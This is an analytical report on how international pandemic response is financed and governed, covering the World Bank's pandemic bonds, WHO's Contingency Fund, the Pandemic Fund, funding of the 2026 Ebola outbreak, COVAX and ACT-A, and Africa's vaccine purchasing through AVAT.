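The World Bank notes that when the outbreak met the PEF's conditions for payment, the poorest countries had reported only 4,653 cases, or 0.62 percent of the world total. On that measure, the money came early in their epidemics. But reported cases depend on testing, and these countries had needed protective equipment before their cases began to rise. A study in Tacheva and colleagues' review argues that money should go to all poor countries when the risk of a pandemic is high, before they have any cases.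 The PEF could not do this because it excluded countries that the outbreak had not yet reached.

Investors in the pandemic bonds lost about $36 million as a group, though another complaint was that they profited at the expense of aid. Insurance Journal's *Why World Bank's Controversial Pandemic Bonds Didn't Function as Hoped* (2020) reports that they had earned $96 million in interest. They then lost $132.5 million of their capital. Donors paid $107.2 million in premiums, including those for the reinsurers' contracts, and poor countries received nearly twice that amount. This was partly luck, since a covered pandemic happened to begin within the three years. Without one, countries would have received nothing from the insurance in return for those premiums.

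The stronger objection is that the World Bank did not need insurance. Olga Jonas, an economist who worked there for more than three decades, told Bloomberg that the Bank already had billions of dollars for emergencies, and that a government able to borrow should do so before buying insurance. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury secretary, compared the PEF to "insuring my toaster". The Bank planned to spend $160 billion over 15 months on the COVID-19 crisis, more than 800 times what the PEF paid out.

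Defenders saw the PEF as a flawed first attempt. An opinion article in Devex argued for improving it, because asking donors for money after a crisis has begun also causes delays. Lawyers at the firm Brown Rudnick suggested letting socially minded investors vote on when to give up their money. A second set of bonds would probably have cost more, though. Investors like catastrophe bonds partly because hurricanes and earthquakes seldom coincide with a fall in the stock market, but COVID-19 did. The World Bank did not renew the insurance, and the PEF closed in April 2021.

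### WHO's Contingency Fund

WHO's member states created the Contingency Fund for Emergencies in 2015. Money is released after WHO grades the emergency and its managers approve a request, and no numerical threshold has to be met. The money can be available within 24 hours. WHO's *2020 Annual report* (2021) states that 90 percent of allocations of $500,000 or less met the 24-hour target in 2020, though larger ones often took longer.

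The $8.9 million released at the start of COVID-19 paid for technical advice and protective equipment, and reached every WHO region. By the end of the year the fund had allocated $12.9 million to the pandemic, which WHO called "a drop in the ocean". The PEF's payout was about 15 times larger, but none of it was available until late April. Discretion also let WHO support emergencies that no insurance contract would have covered, including the explosion in Beirut's port. But discretion can also lead to spending outside a fund's purpose. WHO's external auditor noted that using the fund to sustain the long Ebola response in Congo was outside its scope, but accepted that the circumstances were exceptional.

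The fund's main weakness is how it is replenished. Donors to each emergency were supposed to reimburse what WHO had spent at the start, so that the money could be reused. WHO recovered about 40 percent of the 2020 allocations. It got back 98 percent of the money for COVID-19, which attracted many donors, but only 20 percent for the eastern Congo epidemic. New contributions have to make up the difference.

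Those contributions depend heavily on a few governments. Germany provided $138 million of the $353 million that the fund received between 2015 and 2025, according to WHO's list of donors. Germany's annual contribution fell from $10.6 million in 2024 to about $110,000 in 2025. The United States has given only once, about $50 million in 2022. In 2025 WHO released nearly $30 million from the fund and received $10.6 million in contributions to it.

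### The Pandemic Fund and the cost of preparation

Neither the PEF nor the Contingency Fund was meant to pay for preparation. The World Bank approved the Pandemic Fund in 2022 mainly to fill that gap. The fund's first call for proposals, in 2023, attracted requests for about eight times the money on offer. By November 2025 the fund had supported 47 projects in 75 countries, according to the G20 High Level Independent Panel's *Closing the Deal* (2025).

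It is small compared with most estimates of the need:

| Estimate | Amount |
|---|---|
| Annual spending needed in low- and lower-middle-income countries and internationally (World Bank and WHO) | $31.1 billion |
| Share of this that international aid would have to add | $10.5 billion |
| Annual international financing that the G20 panel recommends | $15 billion |
| Annual budget that the panel proposed for the Pandemic Fund in 2021 | $10 billion |
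| Total raised by the Pandemic Fund, as reported in early 2025 | $1.85 billion |

The estimates are not directly comparable because they cover different kinds of spending. They are not neutral either. Jean Kaseya, who co-chairs the G20 panel, heads Africa CDC, which could benefit from more spending. Tacheva and colleagues also say that the long-term returns on preparedness are hard to calculate. But the shortfall is large by any of these estimates. The total the Pandemic Fund had raised since its creation was less than a fifth of the aid gap for a single year.

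The G20 panel wants the fund to keep its focus on preparation, and notes that no comparable fund exists for response. In 2026 the fund's board made an exception for Ebola. It approved $220.6 million in emergency financing for the outbreak in Congo and for nearby countries at risk, according to Africa CDC. That is about 12 percent of the $1.85 billion. Some of the money will strengthen preparedness in countries the virus has not reached, but frequent exceptions would let urgent needs crowd out preparation, which the fund was designed to prevent.

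### Vaccine purchases, loans and the new financial mechanism

Gavi's First Response Fund lets the alliance commit money in an emergency without first raising funds. *The paradox at the heart of the 79th World Health Assembly* (Nishtar, 2026) reports that the fund had released $50 million for the Ebola outbreak by early June 2026. The fund is most useful when there is already a vaccine to buy, as there was for mpox. But the 2026 outbreak involves Bundibugyo virus, a rarer relative of the virus that caused the West African epidemic, and candidate vaccines against it had not been tested in people when the outbreak began.

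Loans could finance much larger purchases. The World Bank's evaluators found that during COVID-19 the Bank had no instrument to help countries commit to buying vaccines in advance. The G20 panel recommends "at-risk" loans, which would let poorer countries order a promising vaccine before regulators approve it. A country would still owe the money if the vaccine failed, so the panel suggests that donors share the loss and that Gavi's fund absorb part of it in extreme cases. To help finance the response itself, the World Bank (2026) now lets countries redirect money from existing projects without a new approval and offers credit arranged before a crisis.

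The panel also proposes that development banks and philanthropies set up a fund to compensate countries for the economic harm of reporting an outbreak quickly. The fund would address an incentive problem that the IHR leave unsolved.

The amended IHR created a Coordinating Financial Mechanism. The Pandemic Agreement, the treaty that WHO's members adopted in 2025, would also use it. Its tasks are to analyse what countries need, identify gaps, direct governments to existing sources of money and encourage voluntary contributions. This could help health ministries find their way among the many funds, but the mechanism is not a new emergency fund and cannot require any donor to pay. It answers to the World Health Assembly, and in 2026 states were still settling its terms of reference.

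### The 2026 Ebola epidemic

Congo declared the outbreak on 15 May 2026. Two days later, WHO released $500,000 from the Contingency Fund, according to WHO's *Contingency Fund for Emergencies (CFE)*. With the $50 million from Gavi and the $220.6 million from the Pandemic Fund, the total is about $271 million, or about 85% of the $319 million that Africa CDC first requested.

But responders could not use money that donors had only promised, and the outbreak was growing faster than the funding. By 25 June, Africa CDC's estimate of the need had risen to $1.4 billion, including humanitarian aid. Donors had pledged $910 million but released only 13 percent of it, about $118 million, according to Xinhua's *1.4 bln USD needed to finance Ebola response* (2026). In July, CNA's *WHO says it has less than half funding needed to fight Ebola* (2026) reported a similar shortage at WHO. Vaccine research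 was also short of money. That month, CEPI's *Bundibugyo R&D Funding Appeal* (2026) asked for $270 million immediately to begin human trials and related work.

The largest pledges came in September, when the United States convened a meeting of foreign ministers in New York. Total pledges reached about $2.9 billion, including $886 million from the United States, according to Africa CDC's *G20+ Mobilises U.S.$2.9 Billion for Ebola Response* (2026). About $700 million of that was newly pledged that week, according to Cullinan's *Almost $3 Billion Raised For DRC's Ebola Outbreak* (2026). A month later, donors had paid only 35 percent of the total, or roughly $1 billion, according to Xinhua's *Africa CDC calls for urgent Ebola funding as cases spread* (2026). By then, confirmed cases had risen from 1,138 in late June to 9,735. By 17 November, WHO (2026) had counted more than 11,000 cases and 5,400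 deaths.

The new funds therefore offered far more money at the very start of an outbreak than was available in 2014, but still not enough. The worst shortage came in the following months, when the response cost more than the standing funds could cover and most of the pledged money had not arrived. Without a proven vaccine, faster payment might not have contained the epidemic, but it would have let responders expand their work while there were still hundreds of cases instead of thousands.

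The Contingency Fund is now poorly placed to help with another emergency. A senior WHO official called its balance "dangerously low" in May, and WHO's mid-year update, *Contingency Fund for Emergencies* (2026), called it "critically low". Donors had contributed or pledged $19.5 million by mid-November, nearly double the 2025 total but less than the fund spent that year. Germany gave $2.3 million of this. According to *Germany Plans More Cuts To Global Health Funding* (Sassmannshausen, 2026), the German government plans further cuts to global health funding in 2027, although some members of parliament are resisting them.

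### Binding contributions or market finance

Governments disagree about how to make the money more dependable. Health Policy Watch's *Mandates or Markets?* describes the dispute at a forum in Geneva in May 2026. Many low- and middle-income countries want legal obligations under the planned Pathogen Access and Benefit-Sharing system. Companies that earn money from shared pathogens or genetic data would pay up to 1.5 percent of their revenue into a fund. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would also reserve at least 20 percent of their production for WHO and donate at least half of that share.

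Germany and other wealthy countries prefer to raise money through development banks and private capital. Their main example is a surge financing initiative that the development finance institutions of the G7 countries and several partners set up in 2024. It would use the institutions' balance sheets to fund advance purchases for poorer countries, so no one would have to ask finance ministers for grants in the first weeks of an outbreak.

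Each side conceded a limit to its own proposal. Viroj Tangcharoensathien, a vice-chair of the treaty negotiations, doubted that the banks' initiative could raise enough, but also warned that regular contributions under the treaty might be too small for a massive emergency. Matthias Seiche, a German official, expected bank financing to help mainly in the first weeks and grants to pay for most of what followed. He added that the money always comes from taxpayers in the end.

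An older scheme combines the two approaches. Since 2006 the International Finance Facility for Immunisation has sold bonds to investors and given the proceeds to Gavi. Eleven governments repay the bonds under legally binding pledges that run for up to 29 years. Investors provide the money up front, and unlike buyers of the pandemic bonds, they do not lose it if an outbreak occurs. The facility had raised about $9.7 billion by June 2024.

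Tacheva and colleagues are sceptical of this model as well. They cite research finding that it delivers money sooner but adds nothing to total aid and diverts part of that aid to interest and fees. It also raised less over 18 years than the estimated aid gap for one year of pandemic work. These are good reasons not to rely on bonds for preparedness, which needs steady annual funding. They matter less for an outbreak, when paying some interest may be better than waiting months for pledges. Even then, governments would have to sign the binding pledges before the outbreak began.

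## The ACT-Accelerator and COVAX

When COVID-19 spread in early 2020, no single international body had the mandate to develop, buy, allocate and deliver vaccines, tests and treatments. CEPI, Gavi and WHO each handled part of this work for vaccines, and other organizations specialized in tests or medicines. Meanwhile, governments were closing their borders and competing for medical equipment.

On 24 April 2020, WHO, the presidents of France and the European Commission, and the Gates Foundation hosted the online launch of the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator (ACT-A), according to *Public health round-up* (2020). ACT-A was a partnership of existing agencies that would cover every step from research to delivery. COVAX was its vaccine arm.

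Using existing agencies avoided the long set-up time that had been an argument against creating a new agency after the West African Ebola epidemic. Speed seemed essential, because Gavi's staff initially thought the pandemic would last about 12 months. ACT-A's official documents also described its loose structure as an advantage, because it kept the partnership nimble and the work was supposed to be temporary.

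### Who led and who decided

ACT-A had four main parts, which it called pillars, although it later described the fourth as a connector between the other three.

| Pillar | Lead organizations | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines (COVAX) | CEPI, Gavi and WHO; UNICEF joined in 2021 | Developing, buying, allocating and delivering vaccines |
| Tests | Foundation for Innovative New Diagnostics (FIND) and the Global Fund | Developing tests and supplying them to countries |
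| Treatments | Unitaid, which helps bring new medicines and tests to poorer countries, and Wellcome | Assessing evidence on drugs, then buying and distributing them |
| Health systems | World Bank and the Global Fund, later also WHO | Financing, protection of health workers, clinical care and supply chains |

Moon, Armstrong and colleagues (2022), in *Governing the Access to COVID-19 Tools Accelerator*, used public documents to trace who could decide what. They found three central bodies, none of which could give orders to the pillars:

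- **The Facilitation Council** advised the agencies, raised money and lobbied for political support. Norway and South Africa chaired it, and 27 governments were members. Its terms of reference gave it no power to make decisions for the agencies or oversee them.
- **The Principals Group** brought together the heads of the lead agencies, the Gates Foundation and drug industry associations to discuss strategy and shared problems.
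- **The Hub**, staffed by WHO and headed by Bruce Aylward, organized meetings and coordinated the work.

ACT-A was not a legal entity, so donors gave money directly to the agencies. Each agency answered to its own board, and at least eight boards were legally responsible for how the money was spent. Aylward could coordinate these agencies but could not overrule them. Moon and colleagues found no accountability framework covering the whole of ACT-A, and concluded that it was unclear who would answer for its failures.

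Poorer countries had little influence at the start. Moon and colleagues found no sign that any low- or middle-income country's government helped create ACT-A. Such governments joined the council several months later, but it could only advise. The Gates Foundation belonged to both the council and the Principals Group, sat on the boards of Gavi, the Global Fund and Unitaid, and funded every lead agency except Wellcome.

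### How COVAX worked

COVAX was meant to prevent a repeat of the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, when poorer countries had to wait for rich countries to donate their surplus vaccine. It would combine the purchasing power of rich and poor countries and share the doses according to need. Cooper, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *COVAX Facility and AMC Formative Review and Baseline Study*, an evaluation commissioned by Gavi's board, describe the process:

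1. **Countries joined on different terms.** Richer countries paid for their own doses. Donors paid for 92 lower-income economies through the COVAX Advance Market Commitment (AMC). In total, 193 participants joined.
2. **Gavi ordered vaccines in advance.** It signed purchase agreements with manufacturers, often before regulators had approved the vaccines. Ordering several kinds reduced the risk that one would fail.
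3. **WHO and Gavi allocated the doses.** Under WHO's framework, every country was to be offered enough for 20 percent of its population before any country received more. A joint team ran an algorithm to divide each batch, and an independent group reviewed the results.
4. **UNICEF and the Pan American Health Organization (PAHO) bought and shipped the doses.** National health services then gave people the vaccine.

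The name of COVAX's advance market commitment (AMC) was somewhat misleading, because the scheme was mainly a way to raise money from donors. An earlier AMC for pneumococcal vaccine had offered manufacturers a guaranteed market, backed by $1.5 billion and legal agreements that took years to prepare. COVAX's founders considered a guarantee open to all manufacturers but never put one in place.

With British support, COVAX also let richer countries choose an optional purchase agreement that allowed them to order doses for up to half of their population. This concession helped attract influential donors, but it conflicted with the rule that every country should reach 20 percent first. In September 2021, COVAX clarified the rules to limit how many doses high-income countries were allocated.

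Gavi administered the purchasing scheme, the COVAX Facility, and was legally responsible for its contracts. According to *Corruption risks in COVID-19 vaccine deployment*, Gavi's board governed the Facility, while one committee oversaw its finances and another approved business terms. Gavi had experience with vaccine markets and was willing to take more financial risk than UN agencies. But UNICEF normally ran Gavi's tenders, and neither organization had negotiated deals of this size so quickly. The Gavi office running the Facility was understaffed, and some employees burned out.

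COVAX also became more complicated than its founders had intended. Its partners created 18 new governance bodies and adapted at least nine others, which together had more than 550 members. As many as 400 people joined calls of the group for donor-funded countries, so most could only listen. *‘I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised’*, an interview study, found evidence in meeting minutes of persistent confusion about how COVAX related to Gavi's board.

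### Money and doses

COVAX raised money quickly by global health standards, but most of it was not available in 2020, when rich countries were ordering vaccines. The figures for 2020 and 2021 are from Cooper and colleagues, and the final count is from Gavi's *COVAX update* (2023).

| Measure | Target | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Donor money for the AMC in 2020 | $2 billion | $2.4 billion pledged by December, but only $400 million received |
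| Donor money for the AMC by the end of 2021 | $9.3 billion | $10.1 billion pledged and $8.2 billion received |
| All doses delivered by the end of 2021 | 2 billion | Almost 1 billion, to 144 countries |
| Doses for AMC participants by the end of 2021 | 950 million | 833 million |
| All doses delivered by October 2023 | | 1.97 billion, to 146 countries |

COVAX sent its first international shipment to Ghana on 24 February 2021, less than three months after rich countries had begun vaccinating. In the past, poorer countries had typically waited years for new vaccines. Six weeks later, COVAX had delivered 38 million doses to 100 countries. But deliveries remained small and irregular until the middle of 2021, and most of that year's doses arrived in its last months. When COVAX closed on 31 December 2023, it had delivered nearly 2 billion doses, slightly fewer than it had promised for 2021 alone.

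The poorest countries depended most on COVAX. In 2021, it supplied 79 percent of the vaccine that low-income countries received, compared with 38 percent for donor-supported lower-middle-income countries (excluding India) and 1.3 percent for high-income countries that bought through COVAX.

### Tests, treatments and oxygen

ACT-A as a whole was further from its funding goals than COVAX. It asked donors for $31 billion in June 2020. By early 2021 it had commitments of $5.8 billion and needed another $23.7 billion for that year, according to *International Collaboration to Ensure Equitable Access to Vaccines for COVID‐19*.

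Donors also strongly favoured vaccines. By mid-2021, the vaccine pillar had nearly all the money it needed for the year, whereas the testing pillar had 10 percent of what it needed and the health systems pillar 8 percent. This imbalance was the clearest drawback of having no central decision-maker. No one in ACT-A had the authority to move money between pillars, even though countries needed tests to find cases and health workers to give vaccines. A central body might not have solved the problem, since donors could still have earmarked their contributions, but it could at least have set priorities for the whole partnership.

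Responsibility within the testing pillar was also spread across many organizations. By April 2021 the pillar had seven workstreams, whose leaders included Africa CDC, Imperial College London, the World Economic Forum and a laboratory arm of the Mayo Clinic. The vaccine pillar had four workstreams, all led by CEPI, WHO or Gavi.

The treatment pillar had fewer proven products to distribute in its first year, partly because the drugs in WHO's Solidarity trial had shown little benefit. Oxygen was known to help, but ACT-A's published structure in April 2021 listed no workstream on oxygen. Agencies later formed a separate partnership, the Global Oxygen Alliance, to continue work on oxygen after the pandemic, according to *The landscape of public-private partnerships in global health governance*.

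### Why the vaccines came late

Rich countries bought vaccines early. By August 2020, COVAX had one binding purchase agreement, with the Serum Institute of India, the world's largest vaccine maker. The United States already had deals with at least six developers that entitled it to 800 million doses if the vaccines succeeded. The United Kingdom ordered more than five doses per person. Buying several candidates was sensible when no one knew which would work, but governments kept their priority for delivery after several had succeeded. Critics called this vaccine hoarding.

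COVAX's founders had expected rich countries to make some separate deals, but not so many or so quickly. They had hoped these countries would also buy through COVAX as insurance. By the time the founders finished the design, the United States, the European Union, China and Russia had all indicated they would not take part in the joint purchasing. COVAX therefore had much less bargaining power than planned.

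**India stopped exporting vaccine in April 2021, during a deadly second wave of infections.** COVAX had expected 64 percent of the doses in its first three allocation rounds to come from the Serum Institute of India, so it lost its main supplier just as deliveries were supposed to increase. Gavi had paid the company $300 million in advance, partly to expand its factories, and the Gates Foundation bore the initial financial risk. India used most of the resulting vaccine at home, so the investment still protected many people in a lower-middle-income country, but not in the African countries that were waiting for it.

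Cooper and colleagues considered the reliance on the Serum Institute reasonable, because it was unclear whether any other company could have supplied as much in early 2021. COVAX's supply fell sharply that spring because of the export halt, and it could not find a replacement partly because of rich countries' earlier purchases. COVAX signed agreements with Moderna, Novavax and Johnson & Johnson in May, but some of their vaccines still needed WHO's approval and Moderna offered only small quantities for 2021.

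Export limits also affected ingredients and equipment. Cooper and colleagues report a widespread view that the US government slowed vaccine production elsewhere in early 2021 by blocking exports of critical supplies.

**Manufacturers may have put COVAX behind other customers.** COVAX paid an estimated $6.75 for a dose of Pfizer's vaccine, while high-income countries paid $20.85 on average. Its contracts generally had no enforceable delivery dates. Many of the people Cooper and colleagues interviewed believed that companies served richer buyers first, though no company admitted it. Production delays and COVAX's late orders could also explain much of the difference in delivery times. These explanations are hard to separate without public information about each company's delivery queue.

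**COVAX's cash arrived late, but it is disputed whether this delayed its vaccine deals.** Gavi's rules required it to have money available before signing a binding order, and its audit and finance committee initially refused to let it use core funds while it waited for donors to pay their pledges. Gavi has argued that this held up deals, but some senior insiders told the evaluators that no finished deal ever waited for money. COVAX also had substantial funds for months before it signed its agreements with Moderna and Johnson & Johnson, so lack of cash does not explain the delays of 2021 well. It may have mattered more in mid-2020, when an earlier order could have secured a better place in the queue. Even with more cash at that point, COVAX would probably have lost a bidding war with rich governments.

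**Liability rules added delays.** Manufacturers wanted protection from legal claims over side effects, so countries had to agree to cover the cost of claims before receiving doses. Some had to pass new laws. COVAX set up a scheme to compensate people in the donor-funded countries who suffered serious harm, but it was expensive to administer and had made few payments by the end of 2021.

The rules caused particular trouble for refugees and other people national vaccination programmes did not reach. COVAX set aside 5 percent of its donor-funded supply for them, to be delivered by humanitarian agencies if necessary. But these agencies could not take on the legal risk, and manufacturers were slow to waive their demands.

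**Donated doses were useful but hard to plan for.** COVAX had left donations out of its original design because of the experience with H1N1, but after India halted exports, they made up about half of its deliveries in 2021. The largest source was a US government deal with Pfizer, which began at 500 million doses in June and doubled in September. Other donations came in small batches, sometimes close to their expiry date or reserved for particular countries. Some governments refused doses they could not use in time. Donors and COVAX also had to negotiate new legal agreements with manufacturers, which they could have prepared in advance.

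### COVAX's own choices

COVAX could not control most of these causes, but it could decide how to divide the doses it had. Until September 2021, its allocation algorithm did not account for doses that countries had obtained elsewhere. In one round, COVAX allocated 270,000 doses to the United Kingdom for delivery between April and June, although about a fifth of the British population had already received a first dose in February. At the end of 2021, many low-income countries still had vaccination coverage below 10 percent.

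The managers had adopted this policy because self-financing countries had a contractual claim to their doses and data on other supplies were incomplete. They also did not want to penalize countries for finding vaccine elsewhere while COVAX was failing to deliver. But WHO was publishing vaccination rates, which would have given the managers a rough guide to need. In September they began to prioritize countries with low coverage.

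An earlier change would have helped but would not have closed the gap. Participants outside the donor-funded group received about 13 percent of COVAX's doses in 2021, or roughly 120 million. Giving all of these to the donor-funded countries would have increased their supply from COVAX by about 15 percent. COVAX fell more than 1 billion doses short of its 2021 target.

The steps between delivery at an airport and vaccination in a clinic were also badly planned. Gavi expected other organizations, especially the World Bank, to pay for transport, staff and public information. But countries spent more of the Bank's large COVID-19 programme on buying vaccine than Gavi had expected, and the Bank's loans needed government approval. Gavi provided $150 million for refrigeration and technical help in 2020 and approved another $775 million in June 2021, four months after the first international shipment.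 By the end of 2021 it had approved about 60 percent of the $400 million that countries had requested.

These delays did less damage than they might have because there was little vaccine to deliver for most of 2021, but they mattered more as supplies grew. In January 2022, when 34 countries had vaccinated no more than 10 percent of their people, WHO, UNICEF and Gavi set up a joint team to help them. Full vaccination in these countries rose from 3 percent to 28 percent by May 2023, according to RTI International's *Evaluation of COVAX Facility and AMC and COVAX Pillar Delivery Efforts* (2025).

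By then, COVAX faced a surplus. It had ordered from many companies during the shortage and kept accepting donations as demand fell. Cooper and colleagues estimated that the excess could cost several billion dollars. COVAX renegotiated its contracts to reduce waste. Some excess was a reasonable price for insurance against another supplier failing, but the same money would have done more good in 2020.

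### Deaths averted

Researchers at Imperial College London estimated that COVAX's vaccines averted 2.7 million deaths in the 92 lower-income economies by the end of 2022, according to Health Policy Watch's *COVAX vaccines helped avert 2.7 million COVID deaths*. In low-income countries, COVAX doses accounted for about three-quarters of the deaths that vaccines averted. Gavi cites an estimate that all COVID-19 vaccines together averted 13.3 million deaths in the same 92 economies. If the two estimates are comparable, COVAX was responsible for about a fifth of the total.

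These figures come from models that compare what happened with a world without the vaccines, so they do not measure the harm done by late delivery. Fairer distribution in early 2021 would almost certainly have saved more lives, because rich countries were vaccinating people at low risk while health workers and older people elsewhere were still waiting. How many more is much harder to estimate, because it depends on how quickly each country could have used the doses, how many of its people had already been infected and which variants were spreading. One person interviewed for *‘I Think From the Beginning, the Ambitions Were Compromised’* said that most people in African countries had already been exposed to the virus by the time vaccines arrived, which made it harder to persuade them to get vaccinated.

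### The dispute over the model

Critics disagree about whether powerful governments undermined a good design for COVAX, or whether the design gave those governments and drug companies too much influence from the start. *COVAX and the many meanings of sharing* (Storeng, Stein and de Bengy Puyvallée, 2021) takes the second view. It argues that talk of "sharing" vaccines obscured the fact that COVAX did not share decision-making power or the knowledge needed to make vaccines.

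*COVAX and the rise of the 'super public private partnership'*, which Storeng also co-wrote, describes COVAX as a partnership made up of partnerships. Its complexity made it hard to see who represented the public, and it gave drug companies substantial power. The article also argues that COVAX applied a model built for countries dependent on aid to a crisis in which donors wanted the same scarce product. This explains much of what went wrong, because Gavi's usual donors have no reason to compete with poor countries for childhood vaccines, but in 2020 both were bidding for the same COVID-19 doses.

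There is also evidence that drug companies influenced COVAX. They had representatives on Gavi's board and took part in COVAX's early design. They obtained the legal protection they wanted, and Gavi did not require them to share their technology in return for its orders. Cooper and colleagues doubt that COVAX could have imposed this condition, because manufacturers already had more orders than they could fill. Sharing technology can work when a government has something to offer, as it did in Brazil. The country obtained 55 percent of its 2021 doses through agreements with AstraZeneca and the Chinese company Sinovac, but it already had capable manufacturers and invested about $350 million to produce AstraZeneca's vaccine.

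Gavi's staff defended the centralized design as necessary in an emergency. They said consulting every country would have slowed COVAX down, and public criticism would not have changed how rich governments behaved. The speed of the first shipments partly supports the argument about consultation. But that argument doesn't explain why civil society groups had to wait about a year for a regular role, or why COVAX told countries so little about when their doses would arrive. Those failures damaged trust and encouraged countries to look for vaccines elsewhere, including through a separate African purchasing scheme.

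The later evaluations are more favourable to COVAX than to ACT-A. RTI International's evaluation, commissioned by CEPI, Gavi, UNICEF and WHO, concluded that COVAX had become an effective system by 2022 but had not fully achieved its aim of equitable access. Norway and South Africa commissioned an outside evaluation of ACT-A in July 2022. It drew on more than 100 interviews, according to the Norwegian Government's *Lessons learned from the independent evaluation of the ACT-Accelerator*. It concluded that "a different model for pandemic response will be needed in future", as quoted in Health Policy Watch's *COVAX, the Global COVID-19 Vaccine Platform, was ‘Too Ambitious’*.

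Moon and colleagues, who belonged to a group advising WHO on ACT-A's governance, did not think the model should be a single organization, at least in the short to medium term. They wanted the existing agencies to state publicly who decided what, and governments to agree on rules and financing before the next pandemic. They did not claim that better governance would have stopped rich countries from buying up the supply. Cooper and colleagues advised planners to assume that rich countries will put their own populations first. They recommended that one body oversee all the agencies in a future scheme, and that one agency be responsible for coordinating support for vaccination within countries.

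## Africa CDC and the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust

African governments joined COVAX, but in 2020 they also set up their own scheme to buy vaccines. This regional approach splits responsibility by geography. One organization or group of organizations does several jobs, such as surveillance, alerting and joint purchasing, for one part of the world.

Africa has two regional health bodies. WHO's regional office for Africa is a branch of WHO and shares its rules and budget. Africa CDC is an agency of the African Union, so WHO cannot give it orders. The African Union has 55 member states, while WHO's African Region has 47. Sudan, for example, is a member of the African Union, but WHO places it in the Eastern Mediterranean Region. If WHO is slow or short of money, its regional branch will probably have the same problem. An independent agency may be able to act anyway, but it can also contradict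 WHO during an outbreak.

### From Ebola to a continental alarm

African leaders wanted a continental disease agency before Ebola reached West Africa. According to the African Union's *Statute of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention*, they recognized the need at a summit in July 2013, and the Assembly called the matter urgent in January 2014. The epidemic sped up the work, and at an emergency meeting in September 2014 the Union's Executive Council asked for the agency and its regional centres to be running by mid-2015.

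The original statute kept Africa CDC under close control. Its director reported to the African Union Commission, the Union's administration, through the Department of Social Affairs. Devex's *African Union calls for bolstered health emergency infrastructure* reports that the first director, John Nkengasong, had to send memos up through several layers of bureaucracy, which caused delays. The agency could send responders to a cross-border emergency after consulting the affected countries, and WHO had two of the 23 seats on its technical council.

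The revised statute of July 2022 made Africa CDC autonomous and provided for an epidemic fund. It also let the agency declare a "public health emergency of continental security", despite objections from WHO's regional office. Nkengasong, who had by then left the agency, defended the idea at a Devex event, arguing that a regional institution could stop an infection before it threatened the world.

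On 13 August 2024, Africa CDC's Director-General, Jean Kaseya, declared mpox a continental emergency, the first time the agency had used this power (Africa CDC (2024)). WHO declared its own emergency the next day.

The rules for a continental emergency are much vaguer than those for a PHEIC. The statute requires close consultation with affected countries, but it does not define such an emergency or set criteria for declaring one. Africa CDC's advisers drew up criteria for mpox, but a later group could change them. How much the power adds is debatable, since WHO can already declare a PHEIC for an outbreak largely confined to one region, as it did for Ebola in 2014. The power mainly lets African officials declare an emergency without waiting for WHO. A continental declaration could also serve as the intermediate alert that WHO's Emergency Committee wanted in January 2020, though only for Africa.

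### How the Trust bought vaccines

In August 2020 the African Union created a ten-member task team to find COVID-19 vaccines. South Africa's president, Cyril Ramaphosa, chaired the team, and its members included Nkengasong; Strive Masiyiwa, the Union's special envoy; and Benedict Oramah, president of the Cairo-based African Export-Import Bank (Afreximbank). That November the Union set up the African Vaccine Acquisition Trust (AVAT) to buy vaccines for all its members. The goal was to vaccinate 60 percent of the population.

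The task team had reportedly secured 270 million doses from Pfizer, AstraZeneca and Johnson & Johnson by January 2021, according to *Between Ambitious Strategies and Reality*. On 28 March, in AVAT's main contract, Johnson & Johnson agreed to supply up to 220 million doses from the third quarter of the year, with an option for 180 million more (Johnson & Johnson, 2021). UNECA's *Africa announces the rollout of 400m vaccine doses to the African Union* (2021) gives three reasons for choosing this vaccine: one dose was enough, it was easy to store, and a South African company, Aspen Pharmacare, did part of the manufacturing. Masiyiwa added that no other vaccine was available in large volumes.

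The purchase worked in four steps:

1. **Afreximbank guaranteed the order.** It gave Johnson & Johnson a $2 billion guarantee and made a down payment of $330 million in April 2021, according to UNICEF UK's *AVAT to partner with UNICEF in scaling up vaccine deliveries*.
2. **Governments arranged to pay for their share.** They could use their own cash, World Bank financing (World Bank, 2021) or an Afreximbank plan that spread the cost over five years.
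3. **UNICEF handled supply and delivery.** It signed its own agreement with the manufacturer in July (UNICEF USA, 2021).
4. **A separate trust covered serious side effects.** It compensated people without requiring them to prove fault.

AVAT signed with Johnson & Johnson about two months before COVAX did. The guarantee helped by letting AVAT place a large order without first collecting money from dozens of finance ministries.

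The price of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine fell after the contract was signed. Reuters' *J&J, African Union in deal for up to 400 million Covid-19 shots* (2021) put the expected cost at $10 a dose. By August Nigeria was paying $7.50, according to an Afreximbank official cited in Peoples Gazette's *J&J COVID-19 vaccine cost Nigeria $7.50 per dose* (2021). Ojiako (2023), in *Innovative health financing mechanisms*, credits AVAT's pooled buying with lowering costs. But Johnson & Johnson (2023) described $7.50 as its "final global price", so African countries probably got no special discount.

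A full course bought through AVAT still cost less than two Pfizer doses at COVAX's estimated price of $6.75 each. But donors paid for the poorer countries in COVAX, while governments buying through AVAT had to pay themselves or borrow.

### Deliveries compared with COVAX

The 2021 dose counts below come from *Progress with COVID-19 vaccination in the WHO African Region in 2021* (Masresha, Poy and colleagues, 2022), and the 2022 counts come from *COVID-19 Vaccination in the WHO African Region* (Mboussou, Farham and colleagues, 2023). Both studies leave out the eight African Union members outside WHO's African Region, so AVAT's full total may be higher.

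| | AVAT | COVAX |
|---|---|---|
| Contract with Johnson & Johnson | March 2021 | May 2021 |
| First shipment of purchased vaccine to Africa | 5 August 2021 | 24 February 2021 |
| Doses received by the end of 2021 | 22.5 million (7%) | 200 million (59%) |
| Doses received by the end of 2022 | 72.2 million (9%) | 512.1 million (67%) |
| Who paid | Governments, often with loans | Donors, for poorer countries |

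AVAT aimed to deliver almost 50 million doses by the end of 2021 but supplied less than half of that. The region's weekly supply from all sources grew from about 2 million doses in July to 23 million in December, and much of the increase came from donations by rich countries. In December the region received 92 million doses, about four times as many as AVAT supplied all year.

AVAT's share of doses understates its contribution somewhat, because one Johnson & Johnson dose counted as full vaccination and most other vaccines required two.

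By 2022, lack of vaccine was no longer the main problem. Countries in the region had used only 53 percent of the doses they received in 2021. They could also get the Johnson & Johnson vaccine from sources other than AVAT. By the end of 2022 they had received about 285 million doses of it, 37 percent of all doses received, and AVAT could have supplied at most a quarter of those 285 million. Because donors were giving the vaccine away, governments had little reason to borrow money to buy it.

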